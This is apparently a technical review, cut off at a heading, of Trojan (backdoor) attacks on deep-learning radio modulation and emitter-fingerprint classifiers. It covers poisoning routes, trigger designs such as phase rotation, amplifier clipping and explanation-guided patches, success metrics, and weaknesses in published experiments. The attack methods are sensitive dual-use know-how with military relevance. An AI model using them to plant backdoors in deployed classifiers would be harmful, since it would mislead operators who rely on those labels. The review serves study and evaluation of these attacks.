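# Trojan Triggers in Deep-Learning Radio Signal and Emitter Classifiers

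## Radio classifiers and how a Trojan gets into one

A radio signal classifier labels a short recording of a received transmission. A modulation classifier identifies how the signal carries its data, and an emitter classifier identifies the transmitter or its type. Researchers now build many of both from deep neural networks, which learn the labels from large sets of example recordings. An attacker who alters some of these examples, or carries out the training, can leave a Trojan in the model. A Trojan is hidden behaviour that appears only when a signal contains a feature the attacker chose, called the trigger. The model gives a triggered signal the label the attacker picked, called the target class, and labels other signals much as a model without the Trojan would. Much of the literature calls a Trojan a "backdoor". *Trojan Attacks on Wireless Signal Classification with Adversarial Machine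 Learning* (Davaslioglu and Sagduyu, 2019) brought the idea from image recognition to radio, where a person looking at noisy samples is unlikely to notice a small planted change.

### I/Q samples and noise

A receiver multiplies the incoming wave by two copies of a reference tone, a quarter of a cycle apart, and records both results at regular intervals. The two results are the in-phase value I and the quadrature value Q, and together they make one I/Q sample. If the sample is plotted as a point on a plane, its distance from the centre is the signal's amplitude at that instant and its angle is the phase. Engineers usually write the sample as a complex number, I + jQ.

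A transmitter sends data by moving this point between agreed positions, and each stay at a position is a symbol. BPSK (binary phase-shift keying) uses two opposite phases and carries one bit per symbol, while QPSK uses four phases and carries two. 16-QAM uses sixteen positions that differ in amplitude as well as phase.

O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016), in *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks*, start from the simplest textbook model of what arrives:

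$$r(t) = c\,s(t) + n(t)$$

Here *s* is the transmitted signal, *c* a constant gain or loss along the path, and *n* the thermal noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), in decibels (dB), is 10 log₁₀ of signal power over noise power. At 0 dB the signal and noise have equal power, at 10 dB the signal has ten times the power of the noise, and at −10 dB it has a tenth. In real reception, the transmitter and receiver oscillators never run at exactly the same frequency, and this carrier frequency offset makes the received phase drift. Reflections also add delayed copies of the signal, an effect called multipath. Both effects can change a trigger on its way to the receiver.

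### Naming the modulation

Most published work on Trojans in modulation classifiers uses the RadioML 2016.10A dataset or a close relative. In *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio*, O'Shea and West (2016) describe how they simulated it with an open-source software-radio toolkit. They took the bits for the digital signals from the works of Shakespeare and the speech for the analogue signals from a podcast episode. The simulation then added drifting frequency and sampling-rate errors, fading and noise. Finally, O'Shea and West scaled every record to the same total energy, so a trigger that only made the whole signal louder would disappear at this step.

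Each record holds 128 I/Q samples, stored as two rows of 128 numbers, and has one of 11 modulation labels, eight digital and three analogue. O'Shea and colleagues estimate that this window spans only 8 to 16 symbols. There are 1,000 records for each modulation at each of 20 noise levels, from −20 to 18 dB, for a total of 220,000.

The accuracy of a classifier without a Trojan depends heavily on the noise. *Mixture-of-Experts Transformer for Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026) reports 63.74% accuracy averaged over all noise levels and 93.5% at the best one, slightly ahead of the five older networks it was compared with. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Meets Classical*, trained their models on only a tenth of the records and found that every method fell towards chance, about one in eleven, below roughly −10 dB. Even at 18 dB, their combined model still confused 16-QAM with 64-QAM,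 whose points overlap, and wideband FM with one form of AM. O'Shea and colleagues had traced that second confusion to pauses in the speech, when both kinds of signal shrink to a bare carrier. Their own headline accuracy of 87.4% isn't comparable with these figures because it comes from an earlier version of the data, 2016.04C, according to the dataset page of DeepSig, the company that distributes it. A count of wrong labels is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the noise level and which classes a clean model already confuses.

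### Naming the transmitter

Emitter classifiers work on flaws. No two analogue circuits leave the factory quite alike, and the small distortions that result make up a transmitter's RF fingerprint. Sankhe, Belgiovine and colleagues (2018), in *ORACLE*, give the standard model for one of them, I/Q imbalance, which arises when the I and Q paths of the transmitter differ slightly in gain or stand slightly off the ideal 90 degrees:

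$$s_d(t) = \mu\,s(t) + \nu\,s^*(t)$$

The asterisk marks the complex conjugate, which is the signal with the sign of Q reversed. A perfect mixer has μ = 1 and ν = 0, but a real one adds a faint mirror image of the signal to its output, and the strength of that image differs from unit to unit. Oscillators add a frequency offset and random phase jitter. *A Comprehensive Survey on Feature Extraction Techniques Using I/Q Imbalance in RFFI* (2025) lists the effects of power amplifiers as compressed amplitudes, distorted phase and memory effects, where the output also depends on recent inputs.

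These marks are faint, and they reach the classifier mixed with marks from other sources. Hanna, Karunaratne and Cabric (2021) point out in *WiSig* that the path through the air and the receiver also leave fingerprints on the signal, since the receiver's circuits vary just as the transmitter's do. Training a network on raw samples does not by itself make it rely on the transmitter's marks over the others.

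Studies of Trojans in emitter classifiers repeatedly use three public datasets. ORACLE, from Sankhe and colleagues, contains signals from 16 software radios of the same model, all sending Wi-Fi frames with the same addresses to one receiver. Their network told the 16 radios apart with about 99% accuracy when the channel did not change. *Open Set Wireless Transmitter Authorization* (2020) introduced the dataset now known as CORES, which has over 300,000 packets from 163 off-the-shelf Wi-Fi transmitters, also recorded by one receiver. WiSig has about 10 million packets from 174 Wi-Fi transmitters, recorded by 41 receivers on four days spread over a month. Because ORACLE and CORES each used a single receiver, researchers cannot use them to test what happens when the receiver changes.

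### What electronic support does with the two labels

Electronic support, the listening side of electronic warfare, uses passive systems to detect, intercept, identify and locate sources of electromagnetic energy (Association of Old Crows, *EW Glossary of Terms*, 2026). Modulation classification comes early in that work because, as Yin and colleagues note, a receiver must identify the modulation of an intercepted waveform before demodulating it, often with no other information about the sender. It also comes early in radar analysis, where the waveform helps an analyst narrow down the type of radar. *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys classifiers that separate pulse, phase-coded and frequency-swept radar waveforms. Specific emitter identification then distinguishes individual units. An analyst who can tell one radar from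 another of the same model can join intercepts from different days into a track of the ship or vehicle that carries it. A false emitter label puts a wrong entry into that track, and the signal's content may not contradict it, whereas a false modulation label may come to light if it sends the signal to the wrong demodulator.

### How a Trojan differs from other attacks

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) define the attacker's aim by two conditions in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Attacks on Model-Agnostic RF Fingerprinting*. Let *f* be a clean classifier and *f_b* the one with the Trojan. For an ordinary signal *x*, the two should agree, so *f_b*(*x*) = *f*(*x*). For a signal *x_b* that carries the trigger, *f_b*(*x_b*) should equal the target class, whatever *f* would output. In practice, the two classifiers agree only approximately on ordinary signals.

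To make an adversarial example, an attacker takes a finished model, or builds a stand-in for it, and computes a small disturbance that pushes a signal over the boundary between two labels. This requires no tampering with training. Over radio, the disturbance has to travel through a channel to the receiver, and Sagduyu and Erpek report in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Wireless Security for 5G and Beyond* that disturbances computed without regard to that channel were ineffective. A Trojan attacker acts earlier. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu assume one who can reach the training data but never sees the trained model. Any network may be open to adversarial examples, even if its owner trained it honestly, but a Trojan exists only if somebody put it there, so a defender has data, weights and suppliers to examine.

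Ordinary poisoning also corrupts the training data, but it aims to make the model worse in general, and the drop in accuracy tends to reveal it. A Trojan attacker alters selected samples in one consistent way and tries to keep accuracy unchanged, which is why *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Modulation Classifiers* (2023) rates the backdoor as the harder of the two to detect. Jamming drowns out the signal and does not alter the model. Operators can see a jammed band on a spectrum display, whereas a triggered signal can arrive strong, clear and easy to demodulate, with only its label wrong.

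Imitation is the attack most easily mistaken for a Trojan in an emitter classifier. One transmitter copies another, or replays a recording of it, and a model without a Trojan accepts the copy as genuine. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) tested this with six software radios: four legitimate transmitters, one access point and one eavesdropper that recorded the legitimate signals to replay later. The model identified the eavesdropper's recordings as an authorised device in 95.96% of cases. Given new recordings from a later time and another place, the same model labelled device 4 as device 3 in 98.71% of cases. The study calls this weakness a backdoor, but it is not a Trojan, because nobody planted it and no trigger was involved. The result matters to auditors because a classifier that persistently labels one device as another may be doing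 so only because the location has changed.

### Where the attacker gets in

The simplest way to insert a Trojan is through the training set. In a poison-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to some samples from other classes and changes their labels to the target class, so the network learns to associate the trigger with that class. A clean-label attack alters only the signals and leaves the labels unchanged, so checking labels against a log of what was transmitted could expose a poison-label attack but not a clean-label one. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu single out public and crowdsourced radio datasets as places to hide such samples, since many groups train on them without looking at individual records.

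Changing stored files may be hard in a guarded organisation. Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification*, argue that monitoring may catch the intruder, a restored backup may undo the change, and the data may be stored in a normalised form the attacker did not expect. They propose distorting the signals before transmission instead, so that the people who collect the data record the trigger themselves. This avoids tampering with the stored samples, but the scheme also changes those samples' labels to the target class, so an attacker still has to reach the labels or mislead whoever assigns them.

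When training is outsourced, an attacker can plant a Trojan without touching the customer's data. A contractor or an intruder in a cloud service can change the loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce), and Zhao and colleagues also list attacks on a model's weights or structure. A customer who has collected and checked every recording may therefore still get back a model with a Trojan. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu add that if the classifier runs on a programmable chip, someone could manipulate the chip's code during manufacture.

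The newest way for a Trojan to get into a radio classifier is through a reused model. Labelled radio signals are scarce and unlabelled ones are plentiful, so a developer may start with an encoder network that someone else pre-trained on unlabelled signals and add a small classifier on top. If the encoder maps every triggered signal to nearly the same internal representation, the classifier will tend to give them all the same label, even if its own training data were clean. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu had already identified the general case in 2019, when they described an infected model serving as the starting point for another.

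### Three ways to deliver a trigger

A planted Trojan does nothing until a trigger reaches the model, and in radio, delivering the trigger is harder for the attacker than planting the Trojan. Sagduyu and Erpek observe that an attacker can tamper with data collection from a distance but must send the trigger over the air when the classifier is in use. Some experiments don't include this over-the-air step.

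With a **digital trigger**, the experimenter adds the feature to recorded samples after reception. Zhao and colleagues, for example, write chosen values into one stretch of a stored record of 256 I/Q samples. The trigger doesn't pass through a channel, a second oscillator or receiver hardware, so it arrives exactly as designed. To do the same to a working system, an attacker would need access to the sample stream inside it, and with that much access could probably do damage by easier means.

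A **superposed trigger** comes from a second transmitter, whose signal adds to the victim's in the air. This would let a third party make the classifier mislabel an emitter that is not involved in the attack. But the trigger reaches the receiver by a different path from the victim's signal, with its own delay, strength and phase, and the second transmitter has to send at the right moment.

A **transmitted trigger** is part of the waveform that the emitter sends. The signal and trigger share one path and one oscillator, so they undergo the same distortions and stay aligned in time. An emitter's owner can use this method to get their own emitter misclassified, but not someone else's.

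A paper can describe one route for a trigger and test another. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu describe a transmitted trigger, in which the adversary sends a signal with a small phase rotation built in. Their experiment tests a digital trigger, because it rotates RadioML records that have already been through the simulated channel. Salmi and Bogucka describe a superposed trigger, but their study is entirely simulated, and their equation for the triggered test signals adds the trigger to the victim's signal without a separate channel for the second transmitter. Both results show that a network can learn to associate a trigger with a label, but they give much less evidence about whether the trigger would survive transmission.

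### Measuring a Trojan, and passing the acceptance test

Three figures describe a Trojan's performance. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on signals without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered signals from non-target classes that the model labels as the target. The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that the attacker altered.

The table describes an invented modulation classifier with three classes and a Trojan whose target class is BPSK. The attacker altered 150 of the 3,000 training samples, a poisoning rate of 5%. Each row shows how the classifier labeled 100 test signals.

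| Test signals | Labelled BPSK | Labelled QPSK | Labelled 16-QAM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BPSK, no trigger | 95 | 4 | 1 |
| QPSK, no trigger | 4 | 90 | 6 |
| 16-QAM, no trigger | 1 | 9 | 90 |
| QPSK, with trigger | 96 | 3 | 1 |
| 16-QAM, with trigger | 92 | 5 | 3 |

Clean accuracy is (95 + 90 + 90) / 300, or 91.7%. The attack success rate is (96 + 92) / 200, or 94%. Without the trigger, the classifier labeled only 5 of those 200 signals as BPSK, so the trigger accounts for nearly all of the incorrect BPSK labels.

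An attack's measured success rate depends on which signals are included in the denominator. If the trigger had no effect and an experimenter counted BPSK signals among the successes, the rate would still be (95 + 4 + 1) / 300, or one third. The error is smaller with many classes, but it remains. Poisoning rates also depend on the denominator. Zhao and colleagues divide by the whole training set. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu equate 48 altered samples per label with 6%, which implies a base of 800, the training share of one modulation at one noise level. Two studies that both report "10%" may therefore have altered very different portions of their data.

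Evaluators should also test the triggered signals on a clean model, one with no Trojan. A distortion heavy enough to push the outer points of 16-QAM inwards might fool any classifier, in which case the Trojan isn't the cause of the errors. Noise can mislead in a similar way. At −15 dB a clean network is close to guessing, and if many of its guesses happen to fall on the target class, the attack success rate will look high even without a Trojan.

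Suppose a buyer of the invented classifier requires 90% accuracy on a sealed test set, and the model passes. The test covers only the table's first three rows, and collecting ten times as many ordinary signals would only measure those rows more precisely. According to Zhao and colleagues, users typically evaluate a model on a separate set of benign signals before deployment, and passing that evaluation is one of the attacker's design goals. In their experiments, the Trojan's effect on ordinary accuracy varied. A convolutional network trained on CORES scored 99.5% without the Trojan and 99.7% with it, and the Trojan succeeded on every triggered sample. On ORACLE, the same type of network fell from 93.9% to 87.6%. Anyone with both models would notice that loss, but a buyer normally has only one and can't tell what the other would have scored.

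## Triggers shown to work in modulation classifiers

Researchers have planted Trojans in modulation classifiers using several different kinds of trigger, and most of the published success rates are high. Depending on the attack, the attacker must control the labels, the inside of the network, the transmitter that supplies the training signals, or a second transmitter while the classifier is in use. Most experiments include very little of the path from transmitter to classifier.

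### Rotating the phase

Davaslioglu and Sagduyu considered a receiver that uses modulation to authenticate signals. It recognises a set of waveforms but admits only one, and the attacker wants to get a different waveform admitted.

The trigger turns every I/Q point about the centre of the plane by the same angle θ:

$$\begin{pmatrix} I' \\ Q' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & \sin\theta \\ -\sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} I \\ Q \end{pmatrix}$$

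If θ is 20 degrees, for example, the point (1, 0) moves to (0.94, −0.34). Its distance from the centre is still 1, so the signal's power doesn't change, and scaling all records to the same energy won't remove the rotation. The angles between successive points also stay the same. An ordinary receiver that locks onto the carrier phase before reading symbols would undo the rotation and recover the data.

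In their main test, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu rotated some 16-QAM records and relabelled them 8PSK, a modulation with eight phases and one amplitude. Rotation leaves the amplitudes unchanged, so it was the only consistent difference the network could use to tell these records from ordinary 16-QAM. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu trained the classifier, which had only these two labels to choose from, on 80% of the records and averaged the results of 50 runs. The attack's success rate rose with the number of altered records, and 100 of them were enough to exceed 90% at every noise level. Even with 400 altered records, accuracy on ordinary signals stayed close to that of a clean network.

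They describe the 100 records as 10% of all samples, which is consistent with a total of 1,000, the number of records for one modulation at one noise level. The 100 records are about 6% of the training records for both modulations.

The two-class design makes the attack look easier than it would be against a full classifier. When the only labels are 16-QAM and 8PSK, every misclassified 16-QAM signal is labeled 8PSK and counted as a success. In an eleven-class classifier, a disturbance that merely confused the network could spread the errors over ten wrong labels. Two classes suit the password scenario, where the decision is to admit or refuse, but the experiment can't show whether the trigger makes the network assign a chosen label when there are many.

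The results at low signal-to-noise ratios also need a control. Thermal noise has no preferred phase, so rotating a recording that is nearly all noise barely changes its statistics. If the poisoned network labels 90% of rotated signals as 8PSK at −20 dB, the rotation is unlikely to be the main reason. Running the same rotated signals through a clean network would settle this, but that test isn't among the three accuracy measures that Davaslioglu and Sagduyu define.

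The trigger itself has two further weaknesses. *RF Domain Backdoor Attack on Signal Classification Via Stealthy Trigger* calls the attack heuristic because the rotated points differ clearly from normal signals in the I/Q plane. A receiver whose oscillator isn't locked to the transmitter's also rotates the signal by an unknown amount, which could hide the trigger or imitate it.

### Poisoning the target class without touching its labels

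*Hidden Backdoor Attack against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Modulation Classifiers*, by Yunsong Huang, Weicheng Liu and Hui-Ming Wang, adapts a clean-label attack from image recognition, so it does not need the false labels used in the rotation attack. In its scenario, a receiver's owner trains a classifier on an open dataset that the attacker has contaminated. When a legitimate transmitter later sends an 8PSK signal, the attacker transmits a short patch of random values at the same time, which adds to the signal in the air. The attacker wants the classifier to label the 8PSK signal as BPSK.

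The method depends on how a classifier reaches its answer. Its earlier layers turn the 128 I/Q samples of a record into a list of numbers called features, and its last layer assigns a label to each region of the feature space. Two records that look quite different as waveforms can therefore receive the same label if their features are close. Huang, Liu and Wang exploit this by starting from a genuine BPSK record and looking for a small change *p* that solves

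$$\min_{p}\;\big\|F(y_{\text{8PSK}} + t) - F(y_{\text{BPSK}} + p)\big\|^2 \quad \text{with} \quad |p_i| \le \delta$$

Here *F* gives the features, *t* is the patch, and δ limits the change to any one sample. The altered record still looks like BPSK on a constellation plot and is correctly labeled BPSK, but its features are close to those of an 8PSK signal with the patch. When the owner trains on such records, the network learns to classify that region of the feature space as BPSK. Patched 8PSK signals fall in the same region, so the network labels them BPSK too, even though no training record contains the patch.

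In the main experiment, the patch covered 40 of the 128 samples, or about two and a half to five symbols by the earlier estimate of 8 to 16 symbols per record. At each noise level, the training set held 250 ordinary 8PSK records, 150 ordinary BPSK records and 100 altered BPSK records. The classifier labeled nearly all of the 200 patched test signals as BPSK, and noise made little difference. It made few errors on ordinary signals above −5 dB. The experimenters put the patch at random positions, so an attacker would need to transmit during the record but not at an exact moment.

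This attacker doesn't control the labels, but must alter many records and know the function *F*. The altered records made up 40% of the BPSK class and 20% of the whole set. A dataset's publisher could alter that many, but someone who contributes a few recordings to a shared collection could not. Huang, Liu and Wang assume that the receiver uses a particular pre-trained network, compute the altered records with that network's features, and then fine-tune it as the victim's classifier. If the victim instead trained a different network from scratch, its features might place the altered records somewhere else. They didn't test that case.

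This classifier also had only two classes, and any patched signal that received the wrong label counted as a success. The paper gives the patch's length but not its power relative to the signal, and describes its random values as uniformly distributed in one place and normally distributed in another. The power matters because a strong burst of random values over nearly a third of a record might also make a clean network mislabel the signal. For the air interface, the equation for the received signal adds the attacker's unaltered patch to the 8PSK signal. Huang, Liu and Wang explicitly assume that "triggers are not influenced by channel information".

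### Clipping in the power amplifier

Both attacks described so far require someone to edit stored records. To avoid this, Salmi and Bogucka used the distortion of an overdriven power amplifier as the trigger in their paper on physical attacks, first presented at a conference in 2025. Real transmitters produce this distortion anyway.

Their signals use OFDM (orthogonal frequency-division multiplexing), which sends data on many narrow subcarriers at once. The subcarriers sometimes line up and produce a tall peak, and an amplifier can't follow a peak above its limit *A*. Salmi and Bogucka model it as a hard clipper:

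$$f_{\text{PA}}(s) = \begin{cases} s, & |s| < A \\ A\,e^{j\Phi}, & |s| \ge A \end{cases}$$

Φ is the phase of the sample, so the amplifier cuts the height of the peak and keeps its angle. The attacker changes the samples near the limit before they enter the amplifier, and the amplifier then distorts the signal differently from how it otherwise would. If *q* stands for that change, the trigger is the difference between the two outputs:

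$$\xi = f_{\text{PA}}(s + q) - f_{\text{PA}}(s)$$

Clipping mixes the subcarriers, so its effects spread across all of them and resemble the distortion from an ordinary overdriven amplifier.

The attack still requires control of the labels, at an unusually fine level. In this simulation each I/Q sample has its own label, and the attack changes only the labels of samples at or near the clipping limit, so someone would have to relabel chosen samples within a recording.

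The amplifier creates the trigger, so the attacker doesn't know its exact shape. To use it, the attacker trains a second network to predict the shape from measurements of the amplifier. A second transmitter then sends the predicted pattern while the victim transmits.

Salmi and Bogucka simulated 10,000 OFDM symbols and eleven modulation classes, and added triggers to 1,000 test symbols. When they poisoned 5% of the symbols, their attack succeeded about 95% of the time at 8 dB and more than 92% of the time from −8 to 10 dB. Accuracy on ordinary signals stayed within about 2% of a clean network's. They also simulated Davaslioglu and Sagduyu's rotation attack, which needed about 12% poisoning to reach 95% success at 8 dB. With 5% poisoning, its success rate fell below 80% in heavy noise. These results suggest that a network can learn the rotation among eleven classes, but Salmi and Bogucka had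 an interest in favoring their own attack and applied the rotation to signals quite unlike those it was designed for.

The training signals pass through a simulated fading channel, but the triggers added at test time do not. Salmi and Bogucka justify this by citing Davaslioglu and Sagduyu as having shown that fading does not affect triggers. But the trigger in Davaslioglu and Sagduyu's 2019 attack is a rotation of the emitter's own waveform. Every echo of that waveform is rotated by the same angle, so echoes can't separate the trigger from the signal. They can separate a clipping pattern that comes from a different antenna, so the 2019 result doesn't show that fading leaves such a pattern unaffected.

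Training and test also differ in how the trigger lines up with the signal. An amplifier clips a signal at that signal's own peaks, so in training the distortion lines up with them. In the test, the simulation picks a trigger at random from those predicted for other symbols and adds it to the victim's signal, whose peaks lie elsewhere. Surprisingly, the network still gave the target label more than 90% of the time, even at −8 dB, where the noise has over six times the signal's power. The paper doesn't name the target class or report how a clean network classified the same triggered signals, so it is hard to tell why the attack succeeded.

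According to Salmi and Bogucka, the eleven modulations are the set that O'Shea and colleagues used, three of which are analogue. OFDM subcarriers carry digital symbols, and the paper doesn't explain how FM speech would fit into them.

### Placing the trigger with an explanation tool

Salmi and Bogucka (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Deep Automatic Modulation Classifiers to Explainable Backdoor Threats*, put the trigger where the classifier is most sensitive. They find that place with SHAP, which measures how much each part of an input contributes to a model's output. SHAP cuts the signal into short windows, replaces some of them with material from other signals, and records how the score for the target class changes. A window has a strong influence if restoring it raises that score by a large amount on average. The attack adds a weak pattern there, built from features typical of the target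 class, and changes the signal's label.

The attacker in this paper supposedly has only the training data, not the network's weights, gradients or design. But SHAP needs the scores of a trained network, and the attacker has to choose the window before the victim trains on the poisoned data. In practice the attacker would need either a stand-in network or earlier access to the victim's scores. The paper doesn't say which network the SHAP explanations came from.

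This simulation is more complete than that of the amplifier paper. The triggers enter the signals before transmission, and both training and test signals then pass through an amplifier model, a fading channel with three delayed paths, and a random phase shift. The test is therefore of a transmitted trigger. Salmi and Bogucka compared it with two earlier attacks that had been designed for stored samples. One adds weak noise at random places in the record, and the other adds a fixed pair of patterns to I and Q. Against a convolutional network, the success rates were:

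| Signal-to-noise ratio | Random-location trigger | Fixed I and Q trigger | Explanation-guided trigger |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −16 dB | 22.7% | 41.4% | 68.7% |
| −4 dB | 39.3% | 46.9% | 70.6% |
| 8 dB | 65.1% | 78.2% | 79.4% |
| 16 dB | 73.6% | 80.5% | 80.3% |

With a strong signal, the explanation tool has no advantage over the fixed pattern. Its lead is largest at −16 dB, where the figure is hardest to believe. Salmi and Bogucka kept the trigger at least 15 dB below the signal in its window. At −16 dB the signal is 16 dB below the noise, so the trigger is at least 31 dB below the noise and has less than a thousandth of the noise's power. A detector that knew the pattern exactly could gain about 18 dB by adding up all 64 samples of the longest window, but the trigger would still be 13 dB below the noise, and the detector would do little better than guessing. The trigger might be easier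 to detect if several of the 14 OFDM symbols in an example carried it, but Salmi and Bogucka don't report how many did.

A simpler explanation is that the network gives the target label to most signals that are too noisy for it to classify, with or without a trigger. Accuracy on ordinary signals would not reveal this, because with eleven equally common classes, a network that gives every such signal the same label is right one time in eleven, as often as one that guesses at random. Counting how often the Trojaned network gives the target label to noisy signals without a trigger would test this explanation. The same count would help interpret the −8 dB results for the clipping trigger.

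The poisoning rate of about 4% stated by Salmi and Bogucka is the portion of one signal that the trigger occupies, calculated by dividing a window of 20 samples by the 512 samples of a symbol. It is not the share of training records that the attacker altered, which the paper doesn't report. The 20 is also puzzling, since the paper elsewhere gives the windows as 32 or 64 samples long and uses 20 for the number of windows.

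Salmi and Bogucka planted the Trojan in a convolutional network, a recurrent network (which reads the samples in sequence) and a fully connected network. Success was similar in all three, though above 10 dB it was slightly lower in the convolutional network than in the other two. A defender who suspects a dataset therefore can't rely on avoiding its Trojan by training another type of network on it.

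This attack succeeded about 80% of the time at best, well below the other three. Passing the test trigger through a channel may explain some of the gap, but the pattern was also very weak and the signals were different, so the comparison can't show how much of it the channel caused.

### Noise, fixed patterns and triggers made for each signal

The two rival attacks in the table above come from 2023 and 2024. Salmi and Bogucka describe Li and colleagues' random-location trigger as low-power Gaussian noise that changes the amplitude of I/Q samples at random places in the record. Because its position varies, a defender can't find the trigger by looking for a repeated disturbance at one point in the poisoned records.

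The fixed I and Q trigger by Vavilapalli and colleagues is called "input-agnostic" because the same pattern is used for every signal. They generate one random vector for I and another for Q, then make the two orthogonal with the Gram–Schmidt procedure. An attacker can prepare the pattern without knowing what the victim will send. That would suit an attack from a second transmitter, although the published attack adds the pattern to stored data. In the amplifier simulation by Salmi and Bogucka, the trigger needed about 15% poisoning to reach 95% success at 8 dB. With 5% poisoning, its success dropped below 70% in heavy noise.

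Two other designs from 2024 instead make a new trigger for each signal. *Wavelet Domain Frequency Steganography Backdoor Attack for Misleading Automatic Modulation Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) splits a signal into components with a wavelet transform, which separates slow variations from fast ones while keeping track of when each occurs. The attack hides the trigger inside these components, so the trigger's shape depends on the signal that carries it. Salmi and Bogucka list this as a clean-label attack.

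In *AT-GAN*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2024) use a neural network to design the triggers. They train three networks together: a generator that proposes a trigger for each signal, a second network that keeps the change small, and the modulation classifier, which learns to respond to the trigger. They argue that the static triggers used in earlier attacks are easy to detect because each leaves the same large mark on every poisoned record. On two benchmark datasets, they report better attack performance and a lower detection rate than the baseline attacks.

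A trigger that depends on the signal is hard to use over the air because the attacker must know the waveform before computing the trigger. An emitter's owner knows its waveform in advance and could build the trigger in. But the dependence on the signal that makes these triggers hard to spot in a dataset also prevents a third party with a separate transmitter from getting someone else's signal mislabelled, unless the third party can predict that signal.

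### The four main experiments compared

All four main experiments used simulated signals and no radio hardware. Only the explanation-guided trigger went through a simulated channel before reaching the classifier at test time. The poisoning rates in the table can't be ranked because they have four different bases.

| Trigger | Delivery described | Delivery tested | Access to labels | Classes | Poisoning rate | Success rate | Setting |
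|---|---|---|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Phase rotation (Davaslioglu and Sagduyu) | Transmitted | Digital, on stored records | Yes | 2 | 100 records, or 10% of one modulation at one noise level | Over 90% | Simulation |
| Hidden patch (Huang, Liu and Wang) | Superposed | Digital, on stored records | No, but needs the network's features | 2 | 40% of the target class | Nearly 100% | Simulation |
| Amplifier clipping (Salmi and Bogucka) | Superposed | Added to received samples, with no channel of its own | Yes, sample by sample | 11 | 5% of OFDM symbols | About 95% at 8 dB | Simulation |
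| Explanation-guided patch (Salmi and Bogucka) | Transmitted | Transmitted, through a simulated channel | Yes | 11 | Share of records not reported; trigger fills about 4% of a signal | 68.7% at −16 dB, 80.3% at 16 dB | Simulation |

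## Triggers shown to work in emitter fingerprint classifiers

Emitter classifiers rely on smaller signal differences than modulation classifiers do. QPSK and 16-QAM look different in a plot of a clean recording, but the waveforms of identical radios sending the same frames differ only in their RF fingerprints. A trigger therefore only has to outweigh the faint part of the signal that identifies the transmitter.

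The standard model of I/Q imbalance illustrates how faint that part can be. If a transmitter's I and Q paths differ by 1% in gain and their phase difference is 1 degree off the ideal 90, the imbalance adds a mirror image with about one ten-thousandth of the signal's power (−40 dB). Real fingerprints combine several flaws, some of them stronger. But a trigger 25 dB below the signal, which would be hard to notice on a plot, has about thirty times the power of this mirror image.

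Faint fingerprints can also cause problems for the attacker, because a poisoned record may disturb the features that the network needs to tell ordinary devices apart and so lower its accuracy on clean records.

Two groups did most of the work described here. One includes lead author Tianming Zhao and Zijie Tang. Tianya Zhao leads the other, which wrote *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Attacks on Model-Agnostic RF Fingerprinting*. Both groups used recordings of real transmitters, whereas the main modulation experiments used simulated signals. But they designed their triggers as changes to the recorded samples, so the triggers are digital.

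### Training the trigger and the network together

*Stealthy Backdoor Attack on RF Signal Classification* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker who works for a cloud training service and controls the whole training process. *RF Domain Backdoor Attack on Signal Classification Via Stealthy Trigger* (Tang and colleagues, 2024) extends the attack and adds a clean-label version.

The attacker doesn't settle on a trigger in advance. The trigger starts as random values with the same spread as ordinary I/Q samples, and training then adjusts it along with the network's weights. In the poison-label version, training tries to reduce the sum

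$$\sum_{\text{clean}} L\big(F(x),\,y\big)\;+\;\sum_{\text{triggered}}\Big[\alpha\,L\big(F(x\oplus\delta),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)+\beta\,\text{MSE}\big(x\oplus\delta,\;x\big)\Big]$$

Here *F* is the network's output, *L* is the penalty for a wrong label, and *x* ⊕ δ is the record *x* with the trigger δ in it. The first term keeps the network accurate on ordinary signals. The second trains it to assign triggered signals to the target class, and the third, a mean squared error, penalises a trigger that changes the record too much. The constants α and β set the balance between the terms.

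For the emitter test, Tang and colleagues used recordings of the 16 ORACLE radios, made from 2 feet away and cut into segments of 128 I/Q samples. The trigger changed at most a tenth of the samples in a segment. They tried it as one block at the start, at regular intervals and at scattered positions. Averaged over all 16 targets, the network assigned the target label to between 99.28% and 99.61% of triggered segments. Clean accuracy was between 97.66% and 98.56%, compared with 98.19% for a network without the Trojan. Both papers report over 99.2% success and a loss of less than 0.6% in clean accuracy, which matches the worst of the three layouts. The network learned the trigger reliably once the attacker poisoned about 1.4% of the training data.

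The same method achieved a 100% success rate on a classifier for 24 modulations, with signals 30 dB above the noise. Its success rate was slightly lower in the emitter test, but the difference is too small to show that emitter classifiers are harder to attack, especially as the networks and segment lengths also differed.

Tang and colleagues measure a trigger's size as the energy of the change divided by the energy of the variations in the whole segment. They treat any ratio below 1 as stealthy, which is generous, since at 1 the change has about as much energy as the signal. Their poison-label triggers were far smaller, at 0.0024 (−26 dB) for the block and 0.0018 (−27 dB) for the regularly spaced trigger. For the scattered trigger, the paper gives 0.011 in one place and 0.0011 in another. When they removed the penalty on size, the ratio rose above 1.5 and the attack still succeeded over 99%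 of the time, so a strong trigger worked no better than one with several hundred times less energy. Even the weaker trigger had around twenty times the power of the mirror image in the example above.

The attack's weak point is delivering the trigger. The attacker must control the training and also get malware into the victim's receiver to write the trigger into the sample stream. In one passage, Tang and colleagues describe an attacker who compromises the transmitter instead, but their experiments don't test a transmitted trigger. The trigger's position is also relative to the start of a segment. Malware inside the receiver can find that point, but an attacker using a distant transmitter normally can't predict where the receiver will cut the signal.

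### Why the clean-label version still needs control of training

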